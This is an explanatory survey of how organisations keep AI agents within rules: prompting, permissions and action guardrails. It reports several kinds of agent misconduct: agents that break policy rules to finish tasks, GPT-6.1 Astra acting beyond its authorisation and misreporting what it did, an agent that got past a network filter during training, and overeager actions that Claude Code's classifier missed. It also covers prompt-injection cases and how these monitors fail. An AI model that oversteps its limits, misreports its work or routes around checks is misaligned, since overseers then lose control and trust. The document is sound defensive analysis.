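Organisations keep many of their rules in manuals and procedures, not in prompts. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, tested whether an agent's compliance with a rule depends on where it finds the rule. They built seven simulated organisations with staff directories, internal documents, chat and work tools, and wrote 97 scenarios in which the agent can't complete its task without breaking a rule. For example, the agent might have to make a set of payments, one of which still lacks a required signature. In one version the user states the rule in the request, and in another the rule appears only in an internal document that the request points to. Code then checks whether the agent changed what it had to leave alone.

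They also varied persistence. In the persistent condition, the system prompt and the user's message told the agent to keep going until the task was complete. If it stopped early, the software sent it a reminder to continue, up to six times. Each reminder included a notice that it didn't come from the user. The table gives average violation rates for 12 open models.

| Where the agent finds the rule | Without persistence | With persistence |
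|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

The agents had usually seen the rules they broke. In 98.3% of the violations of document rules under persistence, the rule had appeared in a tool result before the agent first used a work tool. A language model examined 98 of these violations and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before it acted. The agents most often justified the violations by citing the user's goal.

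Part of the gap between the rows may exist because the document version is harder. In that version the agent has to work out from the tools which items the rule covers, whereas the user's version also states this. But Lee and colleagues interpret the gap as a preference for rules that arrive as instructions, and the instruction hierarchy makes this plausible. A company manual reaches the model as a tool result, the lowest rank in the hierarchy, alongside text that an attacker might have written. Training a model to distrust instructions in tool results might also weaken the effect of genuine rules in documents, though the experiment didn't test this. An organisation can avoid the problem by copying the rules that matter into the prompt.

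These percentages describe what agents do when a task conflicts with a rule and they cannot ask anyone for approval. Every scenario sets up this situation, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents break rules in ordinary work.

Persistence also made runs longer in the experiment, raising the median number of tool calls from 22 to 41 and putting far more text in the model's context. Violations rose too, but length probably isn't the main cause. Among the pairs of runs in which the agent broke the rule only under persistence, half of the violations came before any reminder, when the only difference was the instruction to finish. Sending a bare notice each time the agent stopped, without telling it to continue, had no significant effect in 23 of 24 comparisons. Long runs carry a separate risk if the software shortens the conversation to make it fit. The model can't apply the office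 rule if the shortened version leaves out the fact that it read the deal file.

### Company policy in customer service

The tau-bench family of benchmarks tests agents on more ordinary work, handling requests from simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telephone company under a written policy that the agent receives in full. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that in the second version, tau2-bench, some tasks require the agent to refuse and others to make the correct change, and that success depends on the final state of the database and on what the agent told the customer. *PolicyGuard* (2026) counts 50 airline tasks, 24 of which call for a refusal.

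In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) ran five Qwen models on tau2-bench with only the written policy to restrain them. A language model judged that 9.7% of the conversations contained an action that broke the policy. The rate was about 15% for the two smallest models and between 5.1% and 7.6% for the three larger ones. The researchers also wrote part of the policy as formal rules and replayed the agents' actions against them. By this stricter method, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the database.

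The researchers ran the agents with the formal rules switched on and examined the calls that the software blocked. Of 1,702 blocked calls, 338 would have changed something without the customer's confirmation. Another 411 skipped a required earlier step, such as verifying the customer's identity, although 164 of these broke only rules that the researchers had made stricter than the original policy. Such rules depend on what happened earlier in the conversation. The model had that conversation in its context, but this did not guarantee that it applied the rules.

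Other tests give much lower scores because they also count unfinished work as failure. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, gave agents written manuals, two of them adapted from tau2-bench, and counted a task as passed only if all five attempts succeeded. GPT-5.4 mini passed 21% of the retail tasks and 34% of the airline tasks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 23% and 55%. An agent that never makes a booking fails this test without having done anything forbidden. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer relationship software, separates the two kinds of failure. In 2,640 trials with policy constraints, the agents broke a prohibition in 8.8% and met every requirement in only 66.8%, so most of the failures were omissions.

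All of these figures are uncertain, because people disagree about what complies with a policy. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which studies tau2-bench, human annotators agreed on policy compliance only 65% to 74% of the time, and no automatic evaluator did better than answering "compliant" every time. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that ambiguities in the written policy can be mistaken for agent errors. The 9.7% that a language model found in the Qwen conversations is therefore a rough estimate, while the 33 forbidden calls are a firmer minimum for the rules that the researchers formalised.

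### A small chance, many times over

Even a very reliable agent can become likely to break a rule if it has enough opportunities. Suppose the chance of a violation at each opportunity is p, and the opportunities are independent. The chance of no violation in n opportunities is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is

`1 − (1 − p)ⁿ`

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of violating an instruction at each of 1,000 independent opportunities, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To reduce that to 1%, the rate at each opportunity would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

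Real opportunities to break a rule are often not independent, because the same model reads the same prompt each time and similar situations tend to produce similar mistakes. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, six of the models broke document rules in 50% to 66% of the scenarios without persistence and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%, so no model was close to the average of 32.2%. Violations can also cluster in time. For example, an agent might break a rule only when the rule blocks its task, and then only half the time. If 1 task in 500 creates such a conflict, the average violation rate is 0.1%. At 1,000 tasks a week, most weeks will have a violation if the conflicts are spread evenly. But if all the conflicts in a hundred weeks come from a policy change that affects 200 orders in one week, that week will have about 100 violations and the others none.

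The expected number of violations is one per week in both cases, because expected numbers add up whether or not the events are independent. This makes the expected number a safer basis for planning than the 63%. An organisation can tolerate scattered violations if each one does little harm, but a cluster may do a lot of damage before anyone notices.

In OpenAI's work on the instruction hierarchy, Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini and revise their attacks as they went. Only 1.5% of attempts succeeded, but the attackers made an average of 33 attempts per task and eventually broke 36.2% of the tasks. The formula, which assumes independent attempts, gives about 39%. Hierarchy training cut the success rate to 0.4% per attempt, but the attackers still broke 11.7% of the tasks, compared with about 19% from the formula. Both results may be lower than the formula gives because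 successes were concentrated on the easier tasks or because attempts were spread unevenly.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for October, and gave no new release date. The Wall Street Journal reported details of the internal tests, which other outlets repeated. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued tasks without asking the user's permission and sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe. It also misreported what it had done more often than its predecessor. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

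The press accounts contain no failure rates, so the case can't be compared with the benchmarks. It matters because the new model was more capable than its predecessor and less likely to give up before finishing a task, but worse at staying within its limits. Jain described balancing persistence against staying within limits as difficult, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. The change fits Lee and colleagues' finding that telling agents to finish their tasks made them break more rules.

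The inaccurate reports are a particular problem for prompting. An organisation that relies on instructions may also instruct the agent to report when it departs from them, but a model that broke the first instruction can also fail to follow the second.

### The case for prompting

Astra is a setback, but the trend has mostly favoured prompting. The best models in tests by McCauley and colleagues followed the system prompt more than 95% of the time under pressure, and larger Qwen models broke company policy less often than the smallest ones. However, more capable models can also be easier to attack. In separate tests by Sankar and colleagues, direct prompt injections succeeded in 46.7% of runs with the smallest Qwen model and 74.4% with a model about eleven times its size. The larger model was also much better at legitimate tasks, which take some of the same skills as carrying out an attack.

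The other argument for prompting is that software can apply only the rules that someone has managed to write as code. Sankar and colleagues formalised only the part of each tau2-bench policy that software can enforce on tool calls. Anand and colleagues note that their software, which also checks tool calls, can't ensure that what the agent writes is correct. It takes judgement to decide whether an answer is misleading, whether a complaint is serious enough for a manager, or whether a request falls outside the spirit of a task. A model can use its judgement even in cases that nobody foresaw when the rules were written.

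Prompting also makes other mechanisms work better. Kaptein and colleagues argue that prompting enforces nothing, but they still recommend it because it lowers the rate of attempted violations. An agent that knows the office rule will usually ask the manager first, instead of being refused and looking for another way to send the email.

### When prompting alone is enough

Prompting is enough on its own when the organisation can accept the expected violations. The expected harm is roughly the number of opportunities for a violation, times the chance of one at each opportunity, times the harm each violation does. If an internal assistant breaks a rule to write short summaries 2% of the time, 200 of every 10,000 summaries will be too long. The office rule is different because nobody can recall a deal file once a client has it, and a single failure may cost more than the agent saves in a year.

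This calculation requires an estimate of the failure rate, which has to come from tests of the organisation's own agent, with its own prompt, on tasks that the rule makes harder to complete. If the agent breaks no rule in 300 independent tests, the organisation can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 tests without a violation, and it has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model.

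The estimate also holds only while conditions stay like those in the tests. Most importantly, outsiders must be unable to put text into the agent's context, because an attacker will search for the rare input that makes the agent break its instructions. If outsiders can add text, prompting alone is adequate only when the agent has no tools or data it could use to do serious harm. The agent also needs an acceptable way to stop or ask for help when a rule blocks its task, so that it doesn't have to choose between the rule and the task. Finally, somebody has to be able to notice and correct violations without relying on the agent's own account.

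## What does access control stop, and what does it let through?

In tests by McCauley and colleagues, models whose prompts told them not to call any tools followed that rule only 53.2% of the time when the user pushed against it. An agent without tools cannot call any. Access control is this reliable because software outside the model decides what the agent can do, but that software usually has far less information than the model does.

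### How permissions decide

Many companies already use role-based access control for their staff. An administrator defines roles, such as "sales assistant", gives each role a set of permissions and assigns people to roles. The administrator can assign an agent to a role in the same way. The software then allows a request only if at least one of the requester's roles permits that operation on that resource. Other common controls make similar checks at other points.

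| Control | What the software compares | Example for an office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based permissions | The operation and resource with the permissions of the agent's role | The sales role may read the price folder but not the deal folder |
| Tool allow-list | The tool's name, and sometimes its inputs, with a list | The agent may call the file reader but not the email tool |
| Scoped token | The operation and resource with limits that the issuer attached to the token | The token allows reading in one folder until 5 p.m. |
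| Sandbox | A program's access to files and devices with limits set in the operating system | A script may write only to its own working folder |
| Network limit | The destination of a connection with a list of permitted addresses | A script may connect only to the company's servers |

(A token is a credential that a program presents to a service with each request.)

In their simplest form, these controls don't take into account what the agent has already done in the run. Each also checks only certain details of an action. A network limit, for example, usually checks the destination but not the content, so if the list of allowed destinations includes a public file-sharing site, a script can upload the deal file to an attacker's account there.

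### Why persuading the model doesn't help

Suppose an injected instruction makes the office agent's model request a forbidden email in every run. If the agent has no permission to email outsiders, the software blocks every request. Retrying doesn't help the attacker, whereas at least one of 1,000 attempts would probably get past a defense that fails 0.1% of the time.

Security engineers call the component that makes such decisions a reference monitor. James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force set out three requirements for it: it must check every access, be tamper-proof, and be small enough to verify. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder called the first requirement "complete mediation".

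Complete mediation is hard to achieve for agents because an agent can often produce the same effect in several ways. The guarantee that *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) gives for its monitor holds only if the system intercepts each action before its external effect occurs. An installation can fail this condition without any visible fault. For example, *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) offers a version of its permission system that needs no changes to the agent, because the user just redirects the agent's connections through a separate program. This version can't check the agent's built-in tools, because calls to them don't use those connections.

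A permission check, even one that works correctly, can't stop an action that doesn't pass through it. Two companies with strong reasons to get such boundaries right disclosed failures in 2026. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, OpenAI disclosed that an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

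### More permission than the task needs

Saltzer and Schroeder also formulated the principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Fixed permissions can't achieve this for an agent that does varied work, because they have to cover every task it may receive.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service where programmers store code in repositories. One common kind of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and lets it use them in any repository open to the user. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools in that repository. A narrower token would fit this task, but the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

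Excess permissions were common before agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows. Agents also use the excess. Another study they cite tested agents in 544 scenarios, and 6 of the 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

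A list of allowed tools can be too broad even if it contains only the tools the task needs. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AgentDojo, a test environment with planted injections. The user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the standing order for the rent, which is rising from 1,100 to 1,200. An attacker has planted text in the notice telling the agent to redirect a different standing order to the attacker's account. The legitimate call and the attacker's call use the same tool with different inputs, so a list of tool names has to allow both or refuse both.

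*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which an organisation can narrow an agent's permissions: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which inputs the agent may give it, how much of the result goes back to the model, and how much authority the agent can pass to a sub-agent. A role normally determines only which tools are visible and perhaps some of the limits on inputs.

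### An agent that uses its authority for someone else

In 1988, Norm Hardy described an accident at a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler, which turned source code into runnable programs, had permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. The billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

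Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from both the company and the user, and its request did not show whose authority it was using. The user had no permission to write to the billing file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

An agent that follows an injected instruction makes the same mistake. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which an instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The user's token covered all of these operations, so each would have passed a correct permission check.

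Hardy proposed that the user pass the compiler a capability, an unforgeable permission for one file, instead of a file name. The compiler would then write the debugging output with the user's authority, which did not extend to the billing file. A similar arrangement helps when an agent serves several people, because it can act with the permissions of whoever made the request. It doesn't stop prompt injection, because the attacker's text arrives in a document that the agent reads on the user's behalf, so the agent carries out the attacker's instruction with the user's permissions.

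### Harmless singly, harmful together

The office agent needs permission to read the deal file and to email a client for run B, and each permission is harmless without the other. Removing email stops run B, but it also stops runs A and C, which the office rule allows. Removing access to restricted files instead allows run A but still stops run C.

Some access rules forbid only certain combinations of capabilities, with the aim of taking less away from the agent. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally together. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, follow them to the private data and send that data out. Removing any one of the three prevents this attack.

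Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a limit for each session. An agent should have at most two of the following properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person should supervise the agent. Meta's last property is broader than Willison's because it also covers changes inside the organisation, such as deleting records.

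Such rules can make an agent much less useful. Meta gives the example of Email-Bot, an assistant that reads new messages from anyone, searches the user's inbox for context and sends replies. These are ordinary tasks for an email assistant, but together they require all three properties. To satisfy the rule without supervision, Email-Bot would have to ignore unknown senders, work without the existing inbox, or stop sending replies itself.

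The Rule of Two also differs from the office rule in that it protects against prompt injection and doesn't address an agent that discloses something by mistake. If the deal file and the price list both come from trusted colleagues, run B involves sensitive data and external communication but no untrustworthy input. The Rule of Two therefore allows run B, although no manager has approved the email.

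Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested combination rules at an invented company with six departments. The rules came from the company's written policy and applied before a task began. In three departments, they reduced the role's risk-weighted permissions by 11.5% to 13.6% but blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. The data are synthetic and the permissions coarse, so other companies may get quite different figures. Noyan concludes that software should apply combination rules during the run, when it can respond to the permissions the agent actually uses.

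Parkinson and colleagues propose that access control keep a record of each session's properties, such as having had access to sensitive data. A property stays on the record even after the agent gives up the permission behind it, because the model's context still contains what the agent read. The agent can't clear the record by starting a new session for itself, and its sub-agents inherit the properties.

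In the same proposal, each extra permission uses part of a budget, and uses more as the session approaches a forbidden combination of properties. If the session already has a fraction φ of those properties, the software multiplies the deduction by 1/(1 − φ). With one property out of three, the multiplier is 1.5. With two, it is 3, and the session can't acquire the third however much budget is left. Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested whether agents would plan sensibly when deductions rise this way.

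### Access control that depends on history

Access control that keeps a session memory can enforce rules about earlier steps, and permission rules that depend on history have existed since at least the 1980s. Kaptein and colleagues claim that access restrictions can't enforce such rules. This is correct for the simple lookup they model, and most static deployments work roughly this way.

The best known is the Chinese Wall rule, which Brewer and Nash published in 1989 for consultancies that advise competing companies. They group the companies' files into classes of competitors, such as banks or oil companies. A new consultant may read any bank's files, but after that she can't read any other bank's, though she can still read an oil company's. The software needs a record of what each consultant has read, because two consultants with the same role can have different permissions.

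Yan and Fong implement a more general version in *Efficient IRM Enforcement of History-Based Access Control Policies* (2009). The administrator lists pairs of conflicting operations, and performing either one forbids the other for the rest of the run. The software needs only one yes-or-no value per operation. If the administrator lists reading a restricted file and emailing an outsider as a pair, the rule allows run A and stops run B, but it also stops run C because it has no exception for approval. It also prevents an agent that has emailed a client from reading the deal file afterwards, even though the office rule allows it.

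In 2003, Abadi and Fournet, in *Access Control based on Execution History*, used history to calculate what a running program may do. They were concerned with trusted software that calls untrusted code. An older technique, stack inspection, limits the untrusted code's permissions while it runs but ignores it once it has finished. By then it may have changed something that the trusted software relies on, such as the name of a file to delete. Abadi and Fournet's system keeps a set of current rights and updates it whenever a piece of code runs:

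`new rights = old rights ∩ rights assigned to that code`

The symbol ∩ means that only rights in both sets remain. If the untrusted code has no right to delete files, the trusted software can't delete files afterwards either, unless it explicitly restores the right.

We can apply the same calculation to the office agent by assigning rights to documents. Reading the price list leaves all the agent's rights in place, while reading the deal file removes its right to email outsiders. This allows run A and blocks run B. In run D, the manager approves before the agent reads the deal file. The calculation handles this correctly too, because reading the file removes the right after the approval. A checklist of past events, which Fong analysed, fails on this case.

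Run C is harder because the approval has to restore a right. Takata and Seki (2009), in *Comparison of the Expressive Power of Language-Based Access Control Models*, prove that in a formal version of Abadi and Fournet's model, no call can enable a later one, because a call never increases the current rights. The office agent would therefore need another trusted component to confirm the approval and restore the right. Yan and Fong's system does allow one step to enable another. In one of their examples, separation of duty, a critical operation can go ahead only after both a manager and an accountant have acted.

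Many organisations already have software that could apply such rules. Attribute-based access control bases its decisions on attributes of the requester, resource, action and circumstances, such as the time of day. It can take history into account if trusted software records the history as an attribute. For example, the document system could mark the agent's session when the agent opens a restricted file, and the approval system could clear the mark. A one-line rule that refuses external email from marked sessions then handles all four runs correctly. Usage control, which Park and Sandhu set out in 2004, makes such updates part of the policy. It also keeps checking during access, so it can withdraw a permission partway through.

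A permission system that keeps a record of an agent's earlier actions can use the same information as a history-aware monitor, though newer rule languages can express more about the whole run.

### Permissions fitted to the task

Progent, the permission system by Shi and colleagues, adjusts an agent's permissions during the run. Its policy is a list of rules about tools and their inputs, and ordinary code checks every call against the list. Calls that match no rule fail by default. A language model writes the policy and proposes updates to it as the agent learns more about the task. In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to do what a colleague's email says:

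1. The policy-writing model receives only the user's request and the list of tools. It writes a policy that allows a search for that email and nothing else.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes to allow the tools for this. The proposal widens the policy, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes to limit Slack messages to that name. This narrows the policy, so the software applies it automatically.
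4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The policy-writing model might fall for it and propose to allow the email tool, but that would widen the policy, and the approver can refuse.

A solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can all be true together, checks whether an update widens the policy. It searches for any call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If there is none, the update is treated as narrowing the policy. An attacker who deceives the policy-writing model therefore can't expand the agent's permissions without approval.

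On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on the agent's ordinary work. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that only steer the agent towards a particular hotel. Least privilege can't prevent these, because booking a hotel is part of the user's task.

The software in that test approved every widening automatically, to simulate a careless user, so the 1.0% rate came mostly from the quality of the policies that the language model wrote rather than from the solver. A fixed policy, written from the user's request alone, reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed the initial policy and every widening, the rate was 0%. Only 6% of updates were widenings, so such a reviewer would have fairly little to do, but real reviewers may be less careful. Parkinson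 and colleagues report that users of one coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests. Many of those requests were probably legitimate, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but it is high enough to make approval doubtful as a final safeguard.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the more basic objection that Progent's guarantees depend on its policies being correct and complete. The code will reliably enforce a policy even if it is too broad.

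Sharma and colleagues tested how broad the policies are by checking whether each permission system would allow particular calls in AgentDojo's tasks, including those in 609 attacks. They didn't run an agent to see which attacks succeeded. An attack counts as open if the system would allow every call the attack needs. The table covers the systems that set permissions by task or by call, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the policies or judging the calls.

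| Permissions | Attacks left open (of 609) | Ordinary tasks completed without and with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool, any inputs | 609 | Not measured |
| Exactly the tools each task needs, any inputs | 99 | Not measured |
| AC4A, which writes one policy per task | 46 | 85.6% and 50.5% |
| Progent | 34 | 87.6% and 87.6% |
| Permission Assistant, which judges each call against the request | 25 | 85.6% and 74.2% |
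| Exactly the tools and inputs each task needs | 1 | Not measured |

A fixed list that covers all of an agent's tasks would leave at least 99 attacks open, and possibly almost all of them, because it must allow everything on the list for each task. Progent left open about a third as many attacks as the exact list of tools did, without reducing the number of tasks completed. AC4A led to far fewer completed tasks, even though Sharma is one of its creators. The test doesn't firmly rank the three systems on security, because their margins of error overlap on a broader measure that counts every unneeded call a system would allow, weighted by harm.

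The 34 open attacks, about 6% of the total, are consistent with Progent's 1.0% attack success rate because an open attack succeeds only if the agent also follows the injected instruction, and often it doesn't. A more persuasive injection could still succeed, since the permission remains open. In the rent task, Progent allowed the correct payment of 1,200 and would also have allowed the agent to set the rent to 0.01 or 12,000.

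Other work from 2026 shows a similar trade-off between tight permissions and finished tasks. At Noyan's fictional company, limits by role removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted permissions that an agent with full access would have. Adding a small model that predicted the permissions each task needed raised this to 84.4%. But 21% of the test tasks then lacked a permission they needed, more than twice the limit Noyan had set beforehand for use in a company. *PRISM* (2026) builds roles by removing tools and checking whether the agent can still complete its task. It reduced the reach of a compromised agent to 15.9% of what full permissions allow, with a task success rate of 78.2%.

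Task-level permissions can also help with history-dependent rules. In run B, Progent's policy-writing model could withdraw permission to send external email once the agent has read the deal file, and the software would apply this change automatically because it narrows the policy. In run C, restoring the permission would widen the policy, so it would need the manager's approval, as the office rule requires. However, a language model decides whether to withdraw the permission, so an organisation that wants certainty has to write that step as a fixed rule.

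### Where access control is enough

A fixed permission is enough when a rule forbids the same action in every run and the agent's work doesn't require that action. An agent that answers questions about the staff handbook can do its job without an email tool, a payment tool or access to deal files, so the organisation can remove all three. A coding agent that works only on test data can have a credential that the live database rejects. The organisation still has to find every route to the forbidden effect, including scripts, built-in tools and credentials left in files the agent can read, but it doesn't have to estimate how often the model would obey the rule.

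If the agent sometimes needs the action, the organisation has to compare the work it would lose by blocking it with the harm it would prevent. Suppose the office agent sends 1,000 emails to clients each month and 10 of them break the office rule. Removing the agent's access to email stops those 10, but also the 990 legitimate ones. Letting the agent save drafts for a person to send keeps most of the benefit, if someone has time to read 1,000 drafts properly.

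Splitting the work between two agents may take less effort. One agent reads deal files but can't email outsiders, and the other emails clients but can't open deal files. Run A still works, neither agent can complete run B alone, and a person handles rare cases like run C. But *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) points out that permissions spread across several agents can still combine. If the first agent can pass a summary of the deal file to the second, they can complete run B together while each stays within its own permissions.

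## What do guardrails on actions add, and does it matter where they run?

Permissions often can't separate a legitimate call from a harmful one that uses the same tool, as in AgentDojo's rent task. A guardrail can allow the first and block the second if it receives information that distinguishes them.

### Four kinds of guardrail

| Kind | What it usually receives | Example for the office agent |
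|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | The agent's whole context, including any injected text | The software prompts the agent's model to compare its draft email with the office rule |
| Validator in the agent's code | The inputs of one call | A function rejects an email with more than ten recipients |
| Rules on the pending call | The tool, its inputs and sometimes their origin | A rule blocks email to any address outside the client list |
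| Second model | Whatever text the developer passes to it | Another model reads the user's request and the draft, then allows or blocks the email |

Validators and rules are ordinary code, so they return the same result for the same call every time. A developer writes a validator into the agent's software, while an administrator can usually change a rule without touching that software. Both catch only what their authors anticipated. A second model can evaluate calls that nobody anticipated, but it sometimes makes mistakes.

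Self-critique has the widest view, but the model that made the mistake also reviews it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar system, YoloFS, which shows a coding agent a summary of what each command changed and leaves the agent to undo any damage. In 102 tasks, a tool that the user had asked the agent to run also deleted or overwrote a project file. The agent undid changes in 66 of these runs, and 33 of the other 36 ended in harm.

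YoloFS did worse on 682 tasks from another benchmark, where the possible harms included leaks. There, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% for an agent with no check. One reason is that an agent can't undo sending a credential to someone.

### Checks inside the agent's own process

Kaptein and colleagues call guardrails "(potentially useful) self-regulation" rather than governance. They object that these checks run inside the agent's own process and under its authority. An agent that can write code could therefore write code that bypasses them. Even if it can't, they argue, nobody can audit, update or enforce the checks independently of the agent.

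The first part of the objection applies only to agents with tools that can run code or edit the agent's own files. Without such tools, the model can't alter a check, even one that runs in the same process as the agent.

The risk applies to agents that can run code, such as Claude Code. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation lists several actions that Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocks by default for this reason. They include writing to the session's own transcript files and sending keystrokes to the terminal window in which Claude Code runs, which would let the agent operate its own interface.

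But moving the check elsewhere does not by itself remove this risk. A script that sends email directly avoids any check attached to the email tool, wherever that check runs. To stop it, the organisation needs a point that all outgoing email must pass through, such as a mail server that accepts messages only from the checking service. Kaptein and colleagues concede that even outside interception rests on "an architectural assumption, not a proven invariant".

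The second part of the objection is stronger. If each team builds its own checks into its agent, a compliance department has no simple way to confirm that fifty agents apply the same rule, or to change the rule for all of them at once. Running the check as a separate service, with its own log and owner, solves this. It also lets the organisation keep the credentials for email or payments in that service, so calls that skip the check fail.

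Kaptein and colleagues object to where the check runs, so an organisation can answer the objection by moving it elsewhere. But moving the check doesn't give it any new information, and a guardrail that receives only the final email call still can't distinguish runs A, B and C.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve most commands and file changes. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode.

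Each proposed action goes through up to three steps. Claude Code first applies fixed rules, which can allow the action, refuse it or require the user's approval. It then allows most read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. In stage one, the model answers only yes or no and is instructed to lean towards blocking. If it flags the action, the same model gets the same text in stage two but reasons before deciding. If it flags the action again, Claude Code blocks the action and tells the agent why, so that the agent can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

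As Anthropic first described it, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't influence the classifier's decision. It also removes tool results, where an attacker's text would appear. Anthropic accepts that this also removes useful evidence. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent found the job's name in a search or made it up.

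Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on a set of real dangerous actions when the explanations and tool results were included. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

In the current version, Anthropic has added the project's standing instructions to what the classifier sees and removed calls that only look something up, such as file reads. In newer versions, Anthropic's server can judge the action, while Claude Code still does the blocking on the user's side. If the server returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action. In an optional mode, the agent writes a program that calls several tools, and the classifier reviews the program once before it runs instead of reviewing each call.

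### Auto mode and the three office runs

Suppose the office agent ran in Claude Code, with the office rule in its standing instructions. At the moment of the final email, the classifier would have the rule, the user's messages and the text of the email. It would have neither the contents of the deal file nor the call that opened it. Which runs it could distinguish would depend on what the user had typed:

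| What the user's messages contain | Runs the classifier can distinguish |
|---|---|
| Neither the restricted file nor an approval | None |
| A request to use the restricted file | A from the other two |
| The manager's approval, typed into the session | C from the other two |
| Both | All three |

The approval helps only if the manager types it. If it arrives as an email or a chat message that the agent reads, it is a tool result, and Claude Code removes it. Even in the last row, the classifier can't determine whether the agent opened the file before or after the approval, so it can't reliably distinguish run C from run D, where the approval came first.

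The classifier can still use clues in the email. Its default rules block messages that contain sensitive details unless the user authorised sending them to that recipient. These rules would probably stop run B if the email quoted the deal file, but they might also stop run C if the manager had approved by email.

An organisation can give the classifier some of the facts it lacks. Claude Code lets the organisation's own code attach a note to the result of a tool call, and the classifier treats that note as trustworthy. The organisation could use a note to report that a file is labelled "restricted", but it would have to test that notes on file reads reach the classifier. A user can also state a limit in the conversation, such as not emailing the client before a review. The classifier treats the limit as a reason to block, but it looks for the user's message again at every check, so the limit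 is lost if the software shortens the conversation and removes that message. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for limits that need a hard guarantee.

### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic measured false blocks on its employees' ordinary work and misses on two sets of dangerous actions. The first set came from real sessions in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. The second set was synthetic and represented attempts to send data out.

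| Test set | Error | Stage one alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Stage two removes about 95% of the false blocks but raises the miss rate to between 2.5 and just over 3 times that of stage one. Both stages receive the same information, so this is the usual tradeoff between false blocks and misses.

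The 17% miss rate is uncertain because the sample is small. About 9 misses in 52 cases gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30% (Wilson method). The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged later, so it omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic used the same 52 cases to tune stage one, which may make that stage's result look better than it would on new cases.

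In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorised by the user. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the project's shared history. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic reports finding no change to the classifier's instructions that fixed this without unacceptable drawbacks.

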